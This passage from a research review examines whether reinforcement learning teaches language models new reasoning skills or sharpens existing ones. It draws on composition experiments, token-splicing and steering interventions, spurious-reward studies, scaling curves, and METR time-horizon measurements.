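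Before RL, the model that could use both methods chose between them at random. During RL, it learned within about 40 steps to match the method to the problem, and then more slowly got better at carrying out the method. Models that could use only one method never learned the other.

To test how models combine skills, Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained problems together so that the answer to one became part of the next. RL on chains of three to five problems produced large gains if the SFT data had included some chains of two, but no gains if it had included only separate problems, even though the model had every skill it needed. They concluded that RL strengthens an existing ability to combine skills but doesn't create one, and noted that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

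### Whether the setups explain the disagreement

The two experiments differ in more than their conclusions:

| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Shortest combination in RL | 2 functions | 3 problems |
| Answers sampled per problem | 16 | 8 |
| Problems available for RL | 50,000 | 1,024 |
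| KL penalty, β | None | 0.05 |
| Chance of guessing the answer | Close to zero | About 1 in 11 |

The KL penalty is unlikely to be the cause, because β = 0.05 still allows a success rate of one in a million to rise to 99.8% under the formula for the ideal policy given earlier.

Starting RL with chains of three probably matters more. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some pairs, and pairs gave it a step towards longer combinations. In the arithmetic task, the SFT examples with chains of two may have provided that step.

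The chance of guessing correctly also matters. The arithmetic problems have only 11 possible answers, so a model that guesses at random gets at least one right in 53% of groups of eight. GRPO then rewards whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' forwards-only model learned little from this. It got 10.7% of the longer backwards problems right before RL and 11.0% after it, close to the 9.1% expected from guessing. A correct string is much harder to guess, so in Yuan and colleagues' task a reward nearly always meant that the model had applied both functions.

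On this reading, the two results are compatible. RL can teach a model to combine skills if the model sometimes succeeds by combining them and the checker can distinguish those successes from lucky ones. This reading is an inference from two experiments that differ in many ways. A direct test would repeat the arithmetic experiment without chains in the SFT data, but start RL with chains of two and require an answer that is hard to guess.

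### Training on the parts or on the whole

Several other studies also found that RL on separate skills isn't enough to teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) ran RL on pairs of mathematical skills but withheld every problem that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often passed 69%, yet in almost all cases the model failed to combine them. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Yuan and colleagues point out that *OMEGA*'s training never rewarded combining skills, and their own model did just as badly after RL on single functions.

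*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training directly, using operations on data structures such as lists and search trees. A single-skill problem might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

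RL on single operations improved Qwen3-4B on those operations but helped little with sequences, while RL on sequences improved both. The pattern was strongest on a task where the model had to work out several branches and then merge them. Every version did this task's single operations almost perfectly, but as the inputs grew, the accuracy of the version trained only on single operations quickly fell to almost zero on the whole task. A small test with real software functions, in which some requests needed one function call and others several, showed the same pattern.

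He and colleagues explain it with a bound much like those for behavior cloning. If a model's error rate on single operations is ε, its chance of failing a sequence of T operations is at most c × ε, where c measures how well the single-operation training covers the situations that arise in sequences. c equals T if the two sets of situations match perfectly, and is at least 10T if some situation is ten times rarer in the training than in the sequences. Errors don't accumulate in the other direction, from sequences to single operations. When a mistake in the first operation ruins the whole sequence, a model can't do well on sequences without getting first operations right.

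The experiment favors sequences in one respect. He and colleagues trained both models for the same number of steps, but each sequence contains several operations, so the model trained on sequences practiced more operations. This could explain why it kept up with the other model on single operations, but it hardly explains why the other model failed on sequences.

The five-step example in the theory section depended on skills from separate steps carrying over to whole problems, and here they mostly didn't.

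Training on short combinations seems to help with longer ones. *Composition-RL* joins existing mathematics problems and compares RL with and without two-part problems. Adding two-part problems to training raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. These are gains in reliability, since the models trained without two-part problems already solved at least 40% of the three-part ones.

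### New arrangements of familiar operations

Solving a longer problem may only require repeating the same procedure more times, rather than arranging known operations in a new way. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) separated these two abilities in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They trained Qwen2.5 models by RL on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the trained models solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles, depending on model size.

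To test whether a model could learn new arrangements, Park and colleagues removed every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C and every four-number puzzle that extends this form. The base model could write such expressions, but it very rarely produced them for the puzzles they solve, even when sampled 512 times as much as in training. During RL on the remaining puzzles, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use the missing forms correctly, first the three-number form and then its extensions.

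This is better evidence of a new combination than the five-number result, because the length stayed the same. But the model only learned when to use an expression it could already write. Its pre-training data also included arithmetic, and quite possibly Countdown itself.

The shape of a solution mattered more than its length. When the final operation was a division, 88% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's proposed expressions were correct if each side contained two numbers, but only 61% were correct if a single number was divided by an expression containing the other three, as in A/(B − C/D). In the second case, the model has to write the division sign before it has worked out the divisor. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. It resembles the chess models' difficulty with long lines.

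### Gains at the edge of what a model can do

In the experiments that found new abilities, RL began on problems that the model sometimes solved, and the gains appeared on harder ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues drew 60% of their RL problems from the easiest level, where the pre-trained model could solve half the problems within 64 attempts. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs and found the widest gaps on longer combinations.

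Problems can also be too easy. In the arithmetic study, both models that knew only one method became less accurate on long problems after more RL on problems as short as those in the SFT data. Only RL on the harder problems improved the method itself.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue examined this dependence in a 2025 study of pre-training, RL, and the mid-training stage between them. According to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the study found that when RL problems are slightly harder than those in pre-training, the model's reasoning improves, and the improvement carries over to even harder problems. Shen and colleagues report that the gains in the study also depended on how much room for improvement pre-training had left.

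GRPO makes such an edge likely, because a group of answers that are all right or all wrong gives it no training signal. The edge shifts to harder problems as RL makes them solvable, or when the developer samples more answers per problem, so the base model alone doesn't determine where it is. A study that fixes the RL problems in advance may therefore stop finding gains simply because its problems have become too easy.

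### Sudden learning after long failure

RL sometimes seems to do nothing for a long time and then succeeds quickly, a pattern called "grokking". Sun and colleagues studied this in 2025 with a set of problems called DELTA. According to Shen and colleagues, Sun's group saw grokking on some problems and complete failure on others.

GRPO can produce a plateau like this, followed by faster progress, without any change in the training rule. While successes are rare, GRPO seldom has one to reward, but each success makes the next more likely.

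The same thing happened more slowly in the rewriting experiment. Merged steps began to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of RL and became more common than single steps after about 12,500. Rejection fine-tuning was ahead for much of early training. A researcher who had stopped the experiment then would have concluded that RL was the weaker method and had taught the model no new procedures.

Negative results are harder to interpret because a plateau before a breakthrough looks the same as one that will never end. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran RL for 500 to 1,000 steps, and Shen and colleagues ran it for 1,000 to 5,000. Longer runs might or might not have changed their results, and steps in different experiments aren't comparable.

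### What small worlds can't show

The positive results show that RL can make a model solve problems it had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, and can do so by building valid procedures absent from the earlier training. The negative results are harder to generalize because they depend on the training setup. For example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's failure to learn to chain problems from 1,024 examples is weak evidence about what a model hundreds of times larger could learn from millions of examples.

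With artificial tasks, experimenters can also decide in advance how much pre-training leaves for RL to add, which is the most uncertain thing about large models. Abdulsalam and colleagues left all merged steps in the rewriting language out of the pre-training data. Web text contains worked examples of most common ways to combine skills, so a large model may have less left to discover in familiar subjects. But it may also know many more skills that nobody has yet combined.

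Chess is an unusually well-controlled setting because a computer can check every move, each puzzle has exactly one solution, and playing well requires no knowledge of the world. Shen and colleagues warn against treating their fitted numbers as predictions for language models, and their largest chess model had only 1 billion parameters.

The evidence on transfer is the least certain. Yuan and colleagues found transfer between two small tasks, but only when the model already had the basic skills for both. He and colleagues found only modest gains on problems that needed skills missing from the training, such as handling points in several dimensions. Large developers train models on many subjects at once, and none of these experiments measures how often skills from one subject would combine with skills from another.

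## What interventions on trained models show

Experiments with invented tasks show what RL can teach a small model, but not which changes in an ordinary RL-trained model produce its higher scores. After RL, a model may write longer answers, open most of them the same way and question itself more often. Some of these changes may matter, and others may be side effects. To tell them apart, researchers make a single change to the base model and measure how much of RL's gain returns:

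recovery = (score of changed base model − score of base model) / (score of RL model − score of base model)

A recovery of 90% means that the change is enough to produce most of the gain, not that the base model could have made the change without help. Recoveries for different changes can overlap, so they needn't add up to 100%.

### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested several changes on the same model and problems. They ran GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, which had received no SFT, and evaluated the model on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. With 16 answers per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

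Their main test splices the two models together as they write:

1. Both models read the answer so far, and each picks its likeliest next token.
2. If the picks differ, the decoder writes the RL model's pick.
3. If they agree, the decoder samples the next token from the base model as usual.

The picks differed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 times per answer. This spliced decoder scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, it recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

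One AIME problem asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The solutions form two families, with 51 and 67 members. The base model failed this problem in all 16 attempts. In one answer spliced together from both models' text, the base model's most likely continuation after the total of 118 was a new section. The answer instead continued with the RL model's choice, "Wait", and the base model then wrote most of a check for overlap between the families. Both contain the pair (0, 0), so the correct count is 117.

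Every spliced answer began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, so Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of that word alone. They also tested whether simple rules could replace the later tokens taken from the RL model.

| Change to the base model | Pass@1 on AIME (%) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0% |
| Force the first word, "Alright" | 13.2 | 35% |
| Force "Alright", then use the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7 | 51% |
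| Use the RL model's top token wherever the models disagree | 18.4 | 90.5% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5 | Negative |

The opening-word result is surprising but not very precise. The base model's score varied by about two points between runs, and forcing "Alright, I" instead of "Alright" gave only 11.6%. Part of the effect may come from the prompt format. In 43% of spliced answers, "Alright" replaced the token "Assistant", which suggests the base model was continuing the chat template instead of starting on the problem.

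The RL model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but adding the word by rule made the base model worse. Under another rule, which inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. Writing "Wait" helps only if there is something to check and the model acts on the result. On a problem about a hyperbola, an inserted "Wait" led the model to reconsider a false assumption, but it kept the assumption and got the wrong answer.

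### Why so few tokens can carry the gain

This result does not show that the base model could already solve these problems with a few nudges. The 4% is the share of tokens that the RL model changed, which doesn't measure how much it contributed, because it read the whole answer at every step and decided whether to step in. Similarly, if a grandmaster watches an amateur play a 50-move game and overrules two moves, the amateur has chosen 96% of the moves but might have had no chance of winning alone.

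Each token taken from the RL model also affects everything the base model writes after it. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the RL model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248.

Whether the base model could have made the same choices depends on how many of them mattered and how likely it was to make each one. A borrowed token is never the base model's most likely token, so its probability under the base model is below one half. If a solution needs ten such tokens and the base model would choose each with probability 0.2, it chooses all ten about once in 10 million attempts, so RL has made the solution practical to reach. If only two matter, the base model chooses both once in 25 attempts, so RL has made the model more reliable.

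Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the borrowed tokens mattered. The number may be small, because about 75% of those in a sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording. The researchers also say their results don't establish whether RL creates new reasoning paths.

They found that choosing the token is harder than finding the position. A classifier given only the base model's confidence and the token's position could identify where RL had changed the probabilities most. It ranked a heavily changed position above another position 97% to 98% of the time. But using the base model's top token where the two models disagreed recovered far less than using the RL model's.

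### Keeping the base model's variety

The spliced decoder also makes RL's useful choices with less of the loss of variety that often comes with them. In 16 answers to a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, the spliced decoder 9.7 and the RL model 3.2. The next table, from a larger run, gives the share of AIME problems solved with different numbers of attempts.

| Model | k = 1 (%) | k = 16 (%) | k = 256 (%) |
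|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| RL | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Spliced | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

The base model caught up with the RL model by 256 attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' tests, but the spliced decoder stayed ahead of both. Its lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. Using the RL model for 92% of answers and the base model for the rest gave only 61.5% at k = 256, so the benefit came from combining the models within each answer. An 8-billion-parameter pair showed a similar pattern.

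The RL model's flat pass@k curve understates the value of what the model learned, because its choices helped more when the base model wrote the rest of the answer. The decoder has to run both models at every token, so this result is useful as a diagnostic rather than as an efficient way to get better answers.

### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If RL only moves probability towards answers the base model already favors, the same effect should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* with power sampling, which draws whole answers in proportion to their base-model probability raised to a power, usually 4.

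This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. In the earlier example, where ten answers begin with A (6% each) and one begins with B (40%), raising the first token's probabilities to the fourth power gives A an 84% chance. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power instead gives B a chance of over 99%, because no single answer beginning with A is likely.

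Computing these probabilities exactly would mean scoring every possible answer, so Karan and Du use an approximate method:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The sampler picks a random position in the answer so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The sampler keeps the new version with a probability that depends mainly on how much likelier it is under the base model.
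4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats.

This uses about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer, but it needs no training or checker. The table shows single-attempt accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The GRPO training used only mathematics.

| Method | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval, coding (%) | GPQA, science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
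| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's gain over ordinary sampling, but low temperature alone recovered 67%. Power sampling's largest lead over GRPO was 60 points, on coding with a Phi-3.5 model, but GRPO had made that model worse at coding. Power sampling did keep the base model's variety, and on MATH-500 its pass@k was higher than GRPO's at every k above 1.

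Power sampling did much less in Zhang and colleagues' tests. On MATH-500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the RL gain for their three model pairs, compared with a baseline of sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already includes some sharpening. On the 120 AIME problems, the average scores were 10.9% for power sampling, 9.9% for ordinary sampling and 11.7% for always picking the most likely token. So on these hard problems, power sampling gave no gain over the simplest way of sharpening, while RL nearly doubled the score.

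Power sampling also raised the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favors likely text may well produce more of it. High probability under the base model is a useful sign of correctness on easier problems but apparently a poor one on AIME problems.

The sampler could be part of the problem, because ten rewrites per block may not get close to the intended distribution for a long answer. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that the original method wastes rewrites on positions where the next token is already nearly certain. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a method that is 7 to 40 times faster. However, when Zhang and colleagues limited rewrites to uncertain positions, the AIME score was still 9.8%. This result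 agrees with the chess study, in which uniform sharpening explained little of how RL changed the model's moves.

### Knowing when to use a reasoning step

Other studies intervene on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes and generates text. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL teaches a model new kinds of reasoning steps or when to use the ones it already has.

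The researchers first sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into a limited set of recurring patterns. They were looking for steps such as checking a result or backtracking. For each category, they then found a steering vector, which is added to the base model's activations to push it towards that kind of step. The base model wrote the answer, and where the two models disagreed about the next token, the trained model's activations determined which vector to add.

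For four models trained by RL alone, this recovered an average of 76% of the gain across three mathematics benchmarks while steering about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it recovered only 11%. Picking the category at random cut recovery to 20% to 28% in the two RL pairs tested, so the choice of step mattered. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while SFT on a stronger model's reasoning teaches new steps.

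The average combines different results for easy and hard problems. With the 32-billion-parameter RL pair, steering recovered 94% of the gain on grade-school problems but 60% on MATH-500 and 49% on a similar set. With the 7-billion-parameter pair, it also recovered about half on both harder sets. The gain on harder problems seems to involve more than the timing of a few kinds of step, or else the vectors are too crude to capture that timing.

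The vectors also drew partly on the RL model, because Venhoff and colleagues trained them to predict its next token. They acknowledge that the low figure for SFT could mean that its changes are harder to express as steering vectors. Still, the contrast between SFT and RL fits the evidence from repeated sampling that learning from a stronger model's solutions can widen coverage more than RL does.

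Even if RL mainly teaches a model when to use its skills, the gain can be large. A model that can check for double-counting but never does will keep answering 118.

### Formatting first, reasoning later

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also examined the internal features of a model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, during training. This is the study in which a base model could solve, within 64 samples, all 29 problems that RL fixed. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by contrast, was already instruction-tuned. The study used the same sparse autoencoder for every checkpoint so that each feature, or pattern, kept the same meaning throughout.

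The features that RL strengthened most responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the markers around mathematical notation. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. Adding these features to the starting model's activations had almost the same effect as a short RL run:

| Model | Correct and in the required format (%) | Correct in any format (%) | Used the required format (%) |
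|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Before RL, with features added | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After short RL | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Accuracy more than tripled on the measure that RL rewarded, but the change was within the margin of error when the grader ignored format. Another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when format was ignored.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also identified a group of features involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the RL model cut its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, but adding them to the base model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain. These features stayed active as the RL model wrote but faded in the base model. Steering with a fixed direction can therefore miss a change in how the model sustains a calculation, and low recovery doesn't prove that the base model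 lacks the ability.

Adding worked examples to the prompt, a simpler intervention, raised a base model's score on grade-school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the RL model's 76.0% without examples. On MATH-500, the examples raised the base model's score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the RL model scored 61.4%. Here too, RL looks more like a way of bringing out existing ability on the easier benchmark.

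### Rewards that carry no information

Researchers can also start from the same base model and vary the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including a coin flip that ignored the answer. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| The model earned a reward for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
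| The answer it gave most often before RL | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so Qwen's improvement with them must have come from its earlier training. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. The effect on Qwen was also much weaker on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended. There, weak and false rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

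Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to reasoning in Python code without running it. Before RL, 65% of Qwen's answers used such code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. RL with false or random rewards raised that share to about 90% or more. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, a rise to 100% would have added 11.5 points, about half of the gain from the coin flip, so other changes must account for the rest.

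### How a coin flip can change a model

Random rewards push each token's probability up as often as down, so the pushes should cancel out. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example where the limit is 20% of the starting value in either direction. For a token that starts at 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 68% can take effect. Once the token falls below 68%, GRPO ignores further downward pushes but still applies upward ones, so tokens that are already very likely become likelier on average.

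This can make a common behavior nearly universal. Whether scores improve depends on whether that behavior helps, which would explain why the same random reward helped Qwen but not Llama.

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen was mostly recalling memorized answers. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark released in 2025, Qwen's rate was zero. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards improved its performance steadily. Random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

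Contamination is hard to dispute for MATH-500, but the arithmetic test doesn't show that it explains the whole effect. Those problems needed five or ten steps with awkward decimals, and Qwen wasn't very good at them. If random rewards work by strengthening good habits, we would expect them to fail on such a task even without contamination. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that what matters is how good a model already is at a task, and a model can be good at a task without having seen leaked test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, still calls the question open. It cites work that found that the bias from GRPO's limit was too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improved.

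Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's base models scored much lower on MATH-500 with the official chat template than without it, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from RL only brought it back to its score without the template.

These problems affect other evidence from Qwen2.5 and MATH-500, including Karan and Du's results. A memorized solution has a high probability under the base model, so power sampling would find it easily. But Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling also gave a modest gain on MATH-500 with a Llama model, so memorization can't be the only reason the method works.

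The coin-flip result shows that a higher benchmark score after RL is not enough to establish a new ability, but it doesn't show that correct rewards only bring out existing ones. On Wu and colleagues' new arithmetic problems, Qwen trained with correct rewards scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model, but Llama trained the same way did not.

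## What the largest systems add to the evidence

Most studies of what RL adds use small open models and short training runs, and larger systems may behave differently. In the first example from these larger systems, RL clearly created skill.

### AlphaZero learned without examples

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) reached superhuman play in chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Sequoia Capital's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence* recounts that AlphaZero started from random moves and knew only the rules. It had no human games to copy, so all its skill came from its own play.

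AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, plus an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore many continuations and usually finds a better move than the one the network rated highest. Training then makes the network imitate the search's choice and predict the result of the game. This is similar to DAgger with the search as the expert, except that the expert improves along with the learner.

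Board games suit this method. A chess position usually has only a few dozen legal moves, so even random players finish games and sometimes win. The rules are exact, so the program can simulate any line of play without error. In self-play the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so neither winning nor losing becomes rare and the reward stays informative. (DeepMind later relaxed one of these conditions with MuZero, which learned how its games worked instead of receiving the rules.)

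AlphaZero shows that RL can create skill from scratch, but not how much RL adds to a language model already trained on most of the web. Proof checkers give mathematics exact rules, like those of AlphaZero's board games, but random text would almost never pass a proof checker, so a language model's first successes depend on pre-training.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The closest thing to AlphaZero among language models is R1-Zero, which the company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek ran GRPO on a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any SFT first. It rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags.

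Training lasted 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers in all. The model's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With a majority vote over 16 answers, the trained model scored 86.7%.

The KL penalty hardly restrained the model. DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.001. At that value, the formula for the ideal policy lets the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one grow by a factor of e^1000. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps.

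R1-Zero showed that a pre-trained model could become a strong reasoner without SFT on worked solutions. But its score could have risen because it became more reliable on problems the base model could already solve, because it learned to solve new ones, or both. If the base model had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem on a single attempt, it would solve 93% of them within 16 attempts. Its chances surely varied a lot between problems, so the true figure would be lower, but we can't tell how much lower from single-attempt scores.

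R1-Zero also wrote longer answers as training went on, so part of its gain came from using more computation per question. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, accuracy jumped. A fairer comparison would give the base model the same total number of tokens, spread over more attempts.

### RL now often costs more than pre-training

Lambert compares the GPU-hours that three models needed for each stage:

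| Model | Pre-training (million GPU-hours) | RL (million GPU-hours) | RL ÷ pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 0.05 |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 (estimate) | about 0.44 | about 4 (estimate) |

Beam is Lambert's main example of RL overtaking pre-training. Its developer, Reflection AI, pre-trained it on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then ran RL on about 10,500 chips for another four weeks. The RL stage produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks. But GPU-hours overstate RL's share of the arithmetic, because RL spends much of its time generating text, which uses the chips less fully.

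Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training fell from 67% to 7% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing power between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training, including RL, rose from 5% to 55%. Some of the post-training computing power runs models that grade answers or monitor the model being trained.

The spending shows that companies find RL worthwhile, but they would pay for reliability and efficiency as well as for new abilities. Reflection AI, for instance, promotes Beam mainly for finishing tasks in fewer tokens (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*).

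A bigger budget doesn't remove the need for coverage either. Lambert says RL for agents now uses about a million environments, each a task with its own tools and checker. Spreading 100 million attempts evenly over a million tasks gives 100 attempts per task. If the starting model solved each task once in a million attempts, it would solve only about 100 of the million tasks even once. Most of the progress on such tasks would have to come from what the model learned on easier ones.

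### Predicting the results of longer RL runs

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores grow with RL computation, C. They fitted this curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, a run makes 50% of its eventual gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that amount and 94% at four times that amount.

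For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the score at 100,000. The score was the model's average success rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from the training set.

The ceiling, A, depends on the training recipe. In one test, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about 0.02. Longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling. When RL stops helping in a small experiment, it may therefore have reached the limit of that recipe, and a different recipe might get further.

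The starting model matters too, as in the chess scaling law. A much larger Llama 4 model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's score with one sixth as much RL computation. Like that law, these curves don't settle whether RL adds ability or only elicits it.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, studied both scaling and coverage in Qwen and Gemma models with 14 and 12 billion parameters, respectively. Their fitted curves predicted later scores better for some training data and subjects than for others. In mathematics, RL usually raised pass@1 but lowered coverage, measured by pass@1024. On a planning task that Qwen rarely solved, RL training on mathematics alone raised pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

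They also compared the strategies behind the answers. After RL, 12.7% of Qwen's answers used a strategy absent from 16 base-model answers to the same question. This suggests that RL may have added new strategies, but a strategy that the base model uses in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of the 16.

Their theory shows how RL can widen coverage without adding new strategies, by changing how often the model picks the ones it already has. Suppose only one strategy works on a task, and the base model picks it in 0.02% of attempts. If RL on other problems raises that share to 2%, pass@1024 on the task goes from 19% to almost 100%.

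### Longer tasks

METR measures progress by time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

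METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that models' abilities in AI research and development are growing fast and getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

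The original paper attributed most of the growth to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. LeCun's (1 − ε)^T argument leaves out the ability to adapt, since it treats every error as permanent.

The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

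Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

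Horizons on real work may also be much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR-style horizons from models' general benchmark scores and compared them with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

The pattern of progress does suggest that RL matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make RL easy to apply. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task with no such check, and that METR's staff judged none of the results useful. But companies also collect more training data for programming and mathematics, so we can't tell from this pattern whether the progress comes from RL or from the data that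 prepares a model for it.

A sequence of models built on the same pre-trained network would be more informative. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, so post-training and RL alone drove 18 months of gains. If that is right, new pre-training can't explain those gains, but SFT on reasoning and longer answers could still explain some of them.

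### A proof that nobody had written

Solutions to open mathematical problems are a stronger test of novelty than benchmarks, since no training text contains a proof nobody has found. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, solved problem 728 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. AI systems solved far more famous problems later that year, but this proof is short enough to examine in detail. Nat Sothanaphan translated it from the proof-checking language Lean into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

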